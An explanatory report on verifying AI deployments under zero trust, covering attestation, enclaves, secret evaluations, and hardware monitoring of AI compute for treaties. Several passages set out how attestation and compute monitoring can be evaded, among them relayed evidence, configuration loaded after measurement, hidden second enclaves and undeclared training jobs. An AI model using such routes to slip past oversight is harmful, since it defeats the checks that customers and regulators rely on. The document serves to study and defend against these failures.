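# Zero-trust verification of AI deployments: attestation and auditing when providers, customers and auditors conflict

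## Who must trust whom in an AI deployment, and what zero trust changes

Zero-trust verification of an AI deployment means checking claims about an AI system against evidence, without accepting any claim because of who made it or whose machine it came from. The claims are mostly mundane, such as which model a company is running, how that model did on a safety test, and what happens to the text people send to it. Checking them is difficult because the organisations involved have good reasons to keep secrets from one another. A developer's most valuable secret is its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, while an outside tester needs to hide its test questions because a developer that has seen them can train on them. The name "zero trust" comes from network security, and most of the tools come from cryptography and chip design.

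Suppose a hospital buys access to a language model that drafts discharge summaries from patients' notes. One company, the developer, trained the model. A cloud firm, the host, runs it and answers the hospital's requests. Before the sale, an outside auditor tested the model for dangerous medical errors, and a health regulator may later ask for proof of the test. The hospital has a contract, a test report and a web address to which it sends notes, but it can't tell from these whether the model at that address is the one the auditor tested.

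### Five parties and their temptations

| Party | Wants to know | Must hide | Could gain by misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the host or the auditor could copy the weights | Weights and training methods | A flattering score sells the model |
| Host | Whether the software it runs endangers its machines | Other customers' data, details of its defences | It can charge for a large model and run a cheap one |
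| Customer (the hospital) | Whether the tested model answers its requests, and where the notes go | Patients' notes | A certificate that nobody reads closely gets the purchase approved |
| Auditor | Whether the model under test is the one on sale | Test questions and scoring methods | A lenient report brings in next year's contract |
| Regulator | Whether the others obey the law | Open investigations, secrets of the firms it supervises | It can cover up a fault that it missed |

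The host has the simplest reason to cheat, because a smaller model costs less to run and the hospital sees only text. *NanoZK* (2026), a proposal for proving mathematically which model produced an answer, assumes that users trust the provider to read their prompts but not to be truthful about which model it ran or what the model produced. Users can therefore trust a party on some matters without trusting it on all of them. A hospital would probably not trust the provider to read its prompts, since they contain medical histories. An honest host can also send out false assurances if an intruder gets into its systems. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which concerns customers who pay to have a secret model trained further on their own data, covers both cases by defining the attacker as a cloud provider that is misbehaving or compromised.

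Developers are tempted to choose which results they report. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading laboratory tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the top scorer. It also cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models examined. Auditors therefore want to keep their test questions secret, because a good score after a leak may reflect little more than memorization.

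Even the hospital and the auditor sometimes don't help establish the truth. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a company's security controls. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower also accused Delve of steering customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the results. Delve denied the accusations, replying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the evidence it allegedly pre-filled consisted of standard templates. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that, by the accusers' count, 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical.

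Whatever the truth about Delve, the market that the story describes is real. Buyers' procurement teams demand a report, the seller provides one, and both sides move on. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, warned company boards about "audit mills" that sell cheap and easy assurance. A hospital that wants an easy pass and an auditor that wants repeat business have no conflict with each other, which limits what any technical method can do. Cryptography helps someone who wants to know the truth when another party would like to deceive them. It does little when both sides of a transaction would rather not look, and the patients, who bear the risk, have no part in that transaction. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want rules against shopping for favourable auditors, which depend more on institutions than on mathematics.

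A public body can also be the party under audit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a government agency that scores grant applications with AI. The agency hides its scoring rubric from applicants, who would otherwise tailor their applications to it, and perhaps also from the outside firm that supplies the model. That firm hides the model's weights. Auditors must still confirm that the agency used the configuration it declared. Earlier research on confidential AI mostly considered a user and a provider, and solutions for two parties do not automatically work for four or five.

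### From the castle wall to the single request

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares the traditional company network to a castle with thick walls and one guarded gate, where anyone who gets inside can move freely. This design failed as staff began to work from home and companies moved their software to rented machines. It also failed whenever an intruder got in, because nothing inside the network slowed the intruder down. From 2004 the Jericho Forum, a security group, publicised de-perimeterisation, which meant no longer treating a place on the internal network as a reason for trust. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later named the approach zero trust.

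Ward and Beyer's *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* describes how Google rebuilt its own systems on this principle after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. In its example, an engineer opens an internal site for reviewing code. On every request, a gateway checks that the person belongs to the engineering group, that the company manages the laptop, and that the person and the laptop each have a sufficient trust level. If any check fails, the gateway refuses the request. Being in a Google office does not help the engineer get access. A laptop that has missed a recent security update may drop to a lower trust level and lose access that it had the day before.

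The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the idea in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request, granting only the privilege the task needs, on a network that the defender regards as already compromised. It uses an airport boarding area as an example of an "implicit trust zone", where passengers and staff are all trusted because theyLpassed through the same security checkpoint. Zero trust aims to make such zones as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever it protects. Rose and colleagues do not claim that the zones can be removed entirely, and they write that uncertainties "cannot be eliminated".

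*Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) gives a common summary of zero trust, which it credits to Microsoft and others: verify explicitly, grant the least access, and assume a breach. NIST's tenets add a fourth principle, checking again as circumstances change. All four apply to the hospital. It asks even a well-known host for evidence of which model answered. The auditor can run tests but gets no copy of the weights. Everyone plans for the possibility that someone at the host is hostile. The hospital also repeats the check after purchase because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

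Google could refuse entry because it owned the laptop, the gateway, the rules and the site behind them. Rose and colleagues limit their tenets to work inside an organisation or with its partners, and exclude anonymous dealings with the public, reasoning that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. In the hospital's case, each party is an outsider to the others, and no party controls access for all of them. A corporate gateway also protects a resource from the person requesting it, whereas the hospital makes the request and needs to check the resource. It therefore needs evidence that it can examine on its own computers, or through someone it chose, without relying on the goodwill of the company under examination.

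"Zero trust" also has a political meaning. In August 2023, Accountable Tech and two other advocacy organisations released a policy framework under that name (Accountable Tech, 2023). *Zero Trust AI Governance* (AI Now Institute, 2023) calls on governments to enforce existing laws immediately, adopt bright-line rules that are easy to administer, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful, roughly as drug makers must. It criticises regimes that rely mainly on auditing, especially by a company's own staff or contracted vendors, though it does call for annual independent assessments. Like the technical approach, it does not take companies at their word, but it concerns which products to permit and who bears the burden of proof. For example, it would ban a predictive-policing model even if the police force could prove exactly which model it was running.

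### Four claims that need different evidence

When the hospital hears that its model is "independently verified", it is hearing up to four separate claims:

1. The auditor tested this model.
2. The test gave this result.
3. The host is serving this model now.
4. Nobody does anything else with the data.

Claim 1 is about identity, which a product name does not establish. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) traces several failures of hosted AI to the mistaken assumption that an identifier fixed which system a security claim was about. The test itself may have been sound, but nothing linked the name in the report to a particular set of weights and settings.

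Claim 2 is about a computation, so its evidence has to cover the test questions and the harness (the prompts, tools, settings and scoring code around the model) as well as the final score. The same model can score well or badly depending on how the tester set it up.

Claim 3 is about the present, so its evidence goes out of date. *Referential Security* points out that a customer of a third-party host cannot know whether it is getting the advertised model or a modified or substituted one. Researchers still consider this one of the more promising claims to prove. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that proving which model version is running is technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful. Developers also want this proof so they can catch tampering by their own insiders.

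Claim 4 is the hardest to verify because it is negative. One good record can support a claim that something happened, but showing that nothing else happened would require checking every log file, backup, support engineer's screen and future training run. No number of clean inspections can prove it, since a single undiscovered copy would make it false. The hospital can't detect copying by inspecting its own files either, because copying leaves the original unchanged. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this the copy problem: whoever shares information gives up control of it and can then rely only on law and reputation. They doubt that anyone can ever truly solve it.

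Two methods partly solve this problem. The parties can replace the negative claim with a positive one by sending the data only into a sealed environment, such as an enclave (a hardware-isolated, memory-encrypted part of a computer), whose software has no route for sending data out. "Nothing else happens to the notes" then becomes "this software, and no other, received them". The new claim is only as reliable as the inspection of the software, since an enclave that runs unreadable code could copy everything out. Alternatively, the hospital can plant invented records and watch for them to surface elsewhere, which may expose a breach but cannot show that there was none. Claim 2 often includes a small negative claim too, because "this was the result" usually implies that nobody threw away other results. The 27 variants call that into question.

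The 2020 paper's larger idea, structured transparency, lets the parties state what they want before they argue about tools. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces an agreement about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues split this into five components and explain them with a letter. The envelope provides input privacy because the postal service carries the contents without reading them. Output privacy means omitting anything that would let the recipient infer more than the writer intended. The signature provides input verification, and the wax seal provides output verification. Flow governance, which concerns who can change the arrangement, corresponds to shipping the letter in a safe that only the recipient can open.

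In the hospital's deployment, input privacy would let the host process notes that it cannot read, and output privacy would keep a published score from revealing the auditor's questions. Input verification would show that the weights under test came from the developer, and output verification would show that the agreed scoring code ran. Flow governance would stop the host from altering any of this alone. Privacy and verification conflict because checking information normally requires seeing it. An auditor who wants to confirm one fact about deleted notes may have to read logs that contain many others. An auditor who has seen everything is also one more party that could misuse it, which raises the question of who oversees the auditor. The framework also leaves open whose wishes the agreed flow reflects, so a company could use it to enforce an exploitative arrangement.

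### Hashes, signatures, nonces, commitments and logs

Almost every method for checking these claims relies on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so if the auditor and the host compute the same value, they hold the same weights, though those weights may still be bad. With ordinary software, a sceptic can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare fingerprints. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that this fails for a trained model because no independent party can recompute the model, so comparing fingerprints can never reveal tampering that happened before the first fingerprint was taken.

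A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. The auditor signs "model 2cf24dba, score 91" with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if the host changes 91 to 97, but it can't detect whether the auditor made up the 91.

A nonce is a number used once to guard against stale evidence. The hospital picks a random number, say 7391 (real ones are far longer), and asks the host for a signed statement that describes its software and includes the number. A statement saved from last month, when the host was still running the right model, would contain a different number.

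A commitment lets someone fix a secret now and show later that it hasn't changed. Suppose an auditor sets a pass mark of 90 and wants to keep it from the developer until after the test. The auditor joins the mark *m* to a long random string *r* and publishes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *m*). After the test, the auditor reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c* to check that the mark is the original one. Without the random string, the developer could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. A plain hash can be enough for model weights, because nobody could guess them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* has the provider publish such a hash for its base model, as the fixed starting point for every later check.

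A transparency log is a public list that people can add entries to, but nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. In a simple version, Monday's entry is "serving model A", and each later entry includes a hash of the one before it. The hospital keeps only Friday's hash. If the host later rewrites Monday's entry, every following hash changes, and Friday's no longer matches the hospital's copy. The host could still omit an entry from the start. It could also show the hospital and the regulator different lists, so readers have to compare what they saw.

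Each device still requires trust in someone, whether the holder of the signing key, the first person to fingerprint the weights, or the readers who compare notes. Larger constructions, such as enclaves, also require trust. According to Trask and colleagues in *Double Blind Evals*, enclaves mean that the cloud firm and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat, but they do not produce a "trustless system". In the team's own trial, the model came from Google DeepMind, the machine belonged to Google Cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the evidence about the software, a dependence that the paper acknowledges.

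Each method should therefore be tested against the thesis that verification moves and narrows trust but does not eliminate it. A hospital that once had to believe everything its host said might now have to believe only that a chip maker kept its keys safe. This is a real gain if the chip maker has less reason to lie than the host, but a much smaller one if the host is also the chip maker.

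## How hardware attestation shows which software is running

When the host loads software into an enclave, the sealed part of a computer where the model would run, the chip signs a description of that software. This signed description, called an attestation, lets the chip maker vouch for what the host loaded without having seen the software itself. The hospital can examine the attestation before sending any patient notes.

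Ordinary encryption hides the notes on their way to the host and on its disks, but a program normally needs them unencrypted in memory while it works on them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware in an enclave encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. In a paper on confidential inference (running a model where the machine's operator cannot read the requests), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists three properties of enclaves: the host's operating system cannot reach the enclave's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof that it is running the expected code.

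Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX protected one application at a time, and developers had to write special software for them. AI services now mostly use confidential virtual machines, which put a whole simulated computer, including its operating system, inside encrypted memory. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z (2026) credits the move to confidential virtual machines with making enclaves practical for general software.

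### From a secret in the chip to the release of the notes

The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker then publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The host owns the machine but never learns the private key. Trask and colleagues, who used such a machine to test a Gemini model, note that these signatures can no longer be trusted if the secrets leak or the maker mishandles its certification keys.

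When the host starts an enclave, the chip creates a separate key for encrypting memory and destroys it when the enclave stops. The software then loads in layers, beginning with firmware and moving through the operating system's kernel to the program that runs the model. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. In a common design, the hardware folds every hash into one running value:

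new value = H(old value, H(next layer))

If the host swaps the kernel, the running hash changes at that step and every later one, just as rewriting an entry in a transparency log changes the hashes from that entry on. The final hash is the measurement, and the chip signs a report containing it and the chip's firmware version.

The report also contains a nonce and a public key, which tie it to this hospital and this conversation. The hospital sends the nonce, and its presence in the report shows that the report is fresh. The enclave generates a new key pair at startup and keeps the private key in encrypted memory, so the design allows only the measured software to read what the hospital encrypts with the public key.

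The hospital's computer now checks the chain of certificates back to the maker, looks for its nonce, rejects firmware older than a chosen version, and compares the measurements with the expected values. It encrypts the notes with the attested key and sends them only if every check passes. The developer can similarly protect its weights by releasing their decryption key only after its own check succeeds.

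Each of these steps can go wrong. Before WhatsApp launched Private Inference, which processes users' encrypted messages inside AMD and NVIDIA enclaves, the security firm Trail of Bits audited it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. The original attestation reports contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have saved its report and connection keys and impersonated it indefinitely. The software on users' phones also accepted the version that the firmware reported, which compromised firmware could falsify. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, added a nonce and began checking the version against AMD's signed certificate.

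Private inference must protect the model's answer as much as the user's question. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw at Venice, a company that resells private inference. Each request carried the key for encrypting the model's answer in its unencrypted part, which Venice's server rewrote every time. An insider could therefore have inserted a different key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code, including Miller's own, had missed the problem.

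Even when a report is carefully linked to a connection, the customer may not know which machine is at the other end. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that ordinary websites use. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying a legitimate server's evidence while the customer encrypted data for a compromised machine. The protocol checks the software's integrity but not the server's location. The weakness affected WhatsApp's system and Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems.

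### Joining the evidence from two chips

Large models run mainly on GPUs, which the report from the machine's central processor (CPU) does not by itself cover. An NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode has its own key, measured firmware and certificate chain. The hospital therefore needs evidence from both chips, and a reason to believe that both worked on its request.

Suppose the host owns two machines. The first runs the approved software on its CPU but has an unprotected GPU, and the second has a confidential GPU. If the host sends the CPU report from the first and the GPU report from the second, both signatures are valid, but the patients' notes still pass through the unprotected GPU.

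To rule this out, the measured software on the CPU must itself check the GPU. It requests a fresh report from the attached GPU, verifies it, opens an encrypted connection to that GPU, and loads the model only if every step succeeds. Gloria Z describes a version from Tinfoil, a private-inference company, in which a small program runs first, collects the GPU's evidence and adds the result to the report that the hardware signs. The hospital then depends on that program having checked the GPU correctly, which is another reason to have its code reviewed.

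Attestation is harder for the biggest models because they do not fit in one enclave. The check must cover every GPU running the model and every connection between them. Trask and colleagues used a single H100 and left multi-machine clusters to future work.

### Why a measurement needs source code behind it

A matching measurement shows only that the enclave loaded the expected file. If the host supplied both the file and the expected value, the hospital learns very little. Someone has to read the program's source code and confirm that compiling it produces that measurement.

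Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time or one machine has a newer version of a library. A reproducible build removes these differences by fixing every input and build instruction in advance. Anyone can then rebuild the program, get the identical file and compare its hash with the one in the attestation report. The hospital can leave this work to an auditor. A single honest outsider can expose a substitution by rebuilding the code and publishing the mismatch.

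Few services reach this standard. In the Gemini trial, Google had published source code and reference values for the enclave's operating system, and outsiders had validated the build process, but they could not reproduce individual builds because each one takes a private signing key as an input. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports a similar obstacle in Google Cloud's firmware, which Google builds with proprietary tools. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds but had not fully achieved them.

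One weaker substitute is to have a build service such as GitHub Actions compile the code and sign a statement linking the result to its source, but the customer must then trust the build service. Another is for the company to compile its code inside another enclave, which attests to the result. Some companies are also opening their code to inspection. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, plans to publish all the software that serves models in its Model Vault product so that auditors can check that the software does not log or leak customers' data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

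The chip, its firmware, the kernel, the drivers and the model server form the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be sound for the guarantee to hold. Outsiders cannot rebuild the chip maker's secret firmware, which makes up the lowest parts of this base. Trask and colleagues accept this because the customer already trusts the same maker to sign the reports. They add that every user of the chip gets the same firmware, so a host cannot use it to target one victim. This argument works well against a dishonest host but does not help a customer who suspects the maker.

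### What a report about AI inference has to cover

Approved server software can run an unapproved model. The audit *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior* (2026) examined six enclave-based systems for AI inference and identified nine recurring classes of failure. In *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, a later post about work from the same team, Kang (2026) gives three examples. A customer's check could succeed even if the model was the wrong one, nobody had checked the generation settings, or no evidence showed that the CPU and GPU had taken part in the same inference. The signatures in such cases can be genuine, but the customer wrongly draws a conclusion about the model from evidence about other software.

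Before the hospital can conclude that the tested model wrote a particular summary, the evidence has to bind at least the following items together.

| Item | What the host could do if the evidence omits it | How the evidence can include it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Load a smaller model into the approved server software | The measured software hashes the weights it loads and reports the hash, or stops if the hash is wrong |
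| Generation settings | Cut the length of the model's reasoning to save money | The signed evidence includes the settings in force for the request |
| Harness | Change the instructions, tools or safety filters around the model | The measurement covers the harness code and its configuration |
| CPU and GPU | Combine valid reports from two unrelated machines | The measured CPU software checks the GPU and opens an encrypted connection to it |
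| Request and answer | Attach a good report to text from another source | The enclave signs hashes of both with its attested key |

The weights need special care because they are large, secret and usually separate from the software that starts the machine. Gloria Z warns that a poor hashing method can give two significantly different models the same hash, even if nobody breaks the hash function. This could happen if the method doesn't specify the order of the numbers. It could also happen if the software hashes the weights before quantisation, which rounds them to save memory, because the model that answers then has different weights from those it hashed.

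A measurement can also miss configuration files. WhatsApp's system loaded some of them after taking its measurement, and a malicious insider at Meta could have used one to make the enclave run extra code that copied out every message. The attestation report would have looked the same. Trail of Bits also found that the host could have inserted fake devices into the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system, and given those devices access to protected memory. Meta now restricts what the configuration files can contain and verifies the tables during startup.

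The harness can also be designed to send data outside the enclave. Gloria Z imagines a user who runs a personal assistant in an Amazon enclave and correctly verifies its software. The assistant sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude over the internet, so Anthropic receives the user's data even though the enclave works correctly. A hospital would have to check whether any tool its model can call also sends data outside the enclave.

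### What can happen after loading

The measurement describes the software at the moment of loading, but the software can change afterward. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that includes a remote-login service, which an administrator could use to edit the program after the chip has signed the report. Designers therefore remove login services, package managers and anything else that could alter the system later. A bug in the remaining software can still let someone alter it.

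NEAR AI, a private-inference provider, suffered such a break-in in November 2026. A flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, let an intruder run code on one of the company's inference servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. According to Miller, an administrative function in SGLang had no password, and a bug in NEAR AI's software exposed it to outsiders. The flawed program was the approved one, so a report based on its launch measurement would have looked normal throughout.

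Because the code was public, an outside firm came close to giving a warning. The firm, teemoon, makes an Android app for NEAR AI and publishes reviews of the software that NEAR AI runs. It noted the missing password in August but missed the two flaws that the attacker combined. Attestation let reviewers know which code to check, but they still had to find the bugs.

Phala, which offers only enclave-based inference, disclosed a breach in the same month. According to Kang, an attacker could read customers' requests even though the hardware was working as designed. Miller explains that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and that the attacker also had to break into systems outside the enclave. Miller thinks a properly used enclave should have stopped the attack.

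Phala lost most of its traffic because of the breach. That traffic came through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI providers, and it stopped after 11 November. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announces the removal of three providers without naming them, and Miller reports that Phala was apparently one. The word "confidential" in Phala's marketing would not have protected a customer who relied on it. The customer's own software has to examine the attestation evidence for each connection and refuse a server in a developer mode.

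Approved software can also leak the customer's data without being attacked or altered, for example by writing a copy of each note to a file that the host can read. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes the general point that attestation proves which code and configuration ran, but not whether they behaved correctly. The usual remedy is to read the code, and Kang's team is trying to replace some of that reading with mathematical proofs of what a program can do with data.

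### Cost and availability

Hardware attestation appears to add little computing overhead. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post about the H100 and did not measure it in their own trial. NVIDIA sells the chip, and its figure is weak evidence of the overhead for models spread over many newer GPUs. The figure is plausible for ordinary use, since most of the extra work is encrypting data that moves between the CPU and the GPU, while the GPU's calculations run much as before. By contrast, proving an answer with zero-knowledge cryptography slows inference by several orders of magnitude, according to Gloria Z.

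Labor may cost more than computing. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck in their enclave tests. A hospital would also have to pay someone to keep its list of expected measurements current, because every software update changes them.

Customers of the biggest AI services mostly cannot buy this protection yet. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, examined Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 and found that none offered enclave-based inference through its standard API. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves, but for customers' own software. According to the review, a legal requirement for enclave-based inference is achievable within two to three years. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

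According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes a cryptographic alternative, attestation works only on particular confidential GPUs and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. But Gloria Z notes that Google's published design for private AI mentions enclave support for TPUs. Even if that support is complete, Google would be both the chip maker and the host.

### Why chip maker and host must not collude

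A dishonest host receives the hospital's traffic but has no signing key that the hospital will accept. A dishonest chip maker can certify any key, but it needs the host's help to cheat because it doesn't receive the traffic. If the two collude, the maker can certify a false key for the host. The host can then run other software without a real enclave and use the key to sign a report listing the approved software.

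A hospital whose main worry is a host that wants to save money can reasonably assume that the chip maker and the host will not collude. AMD, for example, sells chips to many hosts and would endanger that business by forging evidence for one of them. The assumption is weaker if the same government can secretly compel both companies.

The guarantee can also fail without collusion. According to *FlashProve-Next*, a customer must trust the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signs such as timing. An honest maker can make mistakes in any of these. When it fixes a firmware flaw, customers should immediately stop accepting machines that run the old version.

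Chip makers do not promise that their hardware will withstand physical attacks. *πCreds* (2026), a proposal for private digital credentials, notes that researchers have shown it is practical to steal attestation keys through such attacks, and that this theft completely invalidates the guarantees of attestation. A host with a stolen key could forge attestations without the maker's help, so the customer must also trust whoever guards the machine.

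The location of a machine is part of the evidence. Meta limited which CPUs its system would trust and published the identities of authorised machines in outside logs. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google Cloud's attestation offered no real endorsement from Google as the operator of TDX or SEV-SNP machines. Developers responded with Proof of Cloud, a scheme in which witnesses vouch that an enclave belongs to a particular cloud operator. Customers who use it gain evidence that a machine has not been stolen or relocated, but they must also trust the witnesses.

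### When the parties share no trusted chip maker

Two rival governments that had agreed to limit dangerous AI would find these assumptions much harder to rely on than a hospital would. Each would control its own data centres, so it could take as long as it needed to open the machines. Each might also have influence over the chip makers in its territory.

Gloria Z's post, which does not necessarily represent MIRI's views, makes a serious case for using enclaves to verify a treaty. An inspector could confirm, without reading anyone's conversations, that every request passes through the agreed safety filters, so monitoring would not require mass surveillance. The inspector would run much the same check that a customer's software runs at the start of each session. A treaty could therefore build on hardware already in use, which companies have a commercial reason to improve because their customers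 want privacy.

The post's main objection is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware. Chip designs, factories and supply chains are largely secret, and everyone else would also have to trust any inspector allowed into the factory. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some of these designs have reached commercial products, but it is still hard to verify that a finished chip matches its published design.

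Even if every chip produces accurate attestations, each attestation describes only one enclave, and the host can start a second one on the same machine with a different model and no filters. Neither enclave can detect the other. Gloria Z estimates that diverting 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would yield 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, the operator would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

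Parties who reject each other's chips can instead watch the data centre from outside and repeat some of its work. An inspector could tap the network cables and record fingerprints of the encrypted traffic. The operator would declare each job, committing to the model, the input and the output without revealing them. The inspector would later choose jobs at random, and the operator would have to show that they matched the recorded traffic and then rerun them. In the scheme Gloria Z describes, the rerun takes place inside an enclave. Two governments that don't trust the same chip maker would need a machine that both had inspected and sealed, so that the inspector could see the result without taking away the model.

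Random checks can catch widespread lying. If 1% of the declarations are false and the inspector tests 300 declarations at random, the chance of catching at least one false one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. These checks cannot detect jobs that the operator never declared and that never crossed a tapped cable.

Finding those jobs requires physical inspections to count the chips, look for hidden cables and compare the building's electricity use with the declared work. Limits on the cables could also help, since a wire can carry only so much data whatever the software does.

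*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such hardware methods by how ready they are. Power meters already exist and can detect a large group of working GPUs, but they cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads from power, network and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud environments. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

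Ansari argues that inspectors should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because no chip can resist a determined state forever. Counters built into AI chips could record the chips' total work more directly than a power meter can. H100s already contain performance counters of a kind, but these were designed for debugging and would do little to resist tampering by an operator. No working prototypes of purpose-built meters exist. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

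## Testing a secret model with a secret test inside an enclave

The hospital's auditor wants to hide its questions and the developer wants to hide its weights, but an ordinary test exposes one or the other. The developer can read any questions sent through its API, and the auditor would need a copy of the weights to run the test on its own machines. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could stay secret. The two sides can instead run the test in an enclave, where each sends in its secret encrypted and only an agreed result comes out.

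### From two secrets to one signed result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed design for such a test and a small prototype. The auditor shows its test code and questions to a regulator but never to the developer, and the test runs on a machine that neither the auditor nor the developer needs to trust. The design addresses attackers who can alter network traffic or who physically control the machine, but not attackers who only block the test from running.

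Some enclaves have too little memory for the full model, so the developer can first send the encrypted model to an enclave that quantises (rounds) the weights. This enclave hashes the original and the rounded copy, signs a statement linking the two hashes, and publishes it in a transparency log. It then encrypts the rounded copy and returns it to the developer.

For the test, a fresh enclave starts from published software. The developer and the auditor each check its attestation and then encrypt their secrets with the attested key: the developer its weights, the auditor its test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off compartment that keeps the auditor's code and the model away from the software that will do the signing. The test code returns one overall result, such as a percentage, and the enclave signs a record of this form:

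record = Sign(software measurement, H(model), H(test code and questions), H(result))

The enclave publishes the result and the record in the log and shuts down.

Schnabl and colleagues describe the record as binding the model and the test to the result, but in their pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result separately. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, the host could change a score from 71 to 91 on its way to the log and the signature would still verify. Adding the result's hash to the signed data fixes this with almost no extra work. The published protocols also omit protection against replaying old records, which the team acknowledges a real system would need.

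After the test, another enclave runs the model for the hospital. This enclave downloads the signed records from the log, includes them in its own attestation, and shuts down if the developer loads a model with the wrong hash. The hospital sends in a patient's encrypted notes and receives a summary, along with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the notes, the summary and the test result. If the summary contains a dangerous error, the hospital can show the regulator that a model with that test result produced it. Schnabl and colleagues imagine using the same kind of evidence in court after a crash, where the operator of a self-driving car could prove that an audited model was driving.

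The developer must let code that it cannot read run beside its weights, and that code could leak the weights through the result. A short result limits how much can leak. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values and so carries about 10 bits of information, whereas a model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each contains 32 billion bits. If an auditor wants to see every answer, or the calculations behind the answers, much more data has to leave the enclave, which increases the developer's risk. Customers might also extract parts of a model during ordinary use by sending it carefully chosen prompts, a problem that Schnabl and colleagues leave unsolved.

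### What the Cambridge prototype cost

The University of Cambridge team ran a 4-bit quantised version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke abusive answers. They repeated the tests without an enclave on two ordinary processors and on a GPU.

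| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

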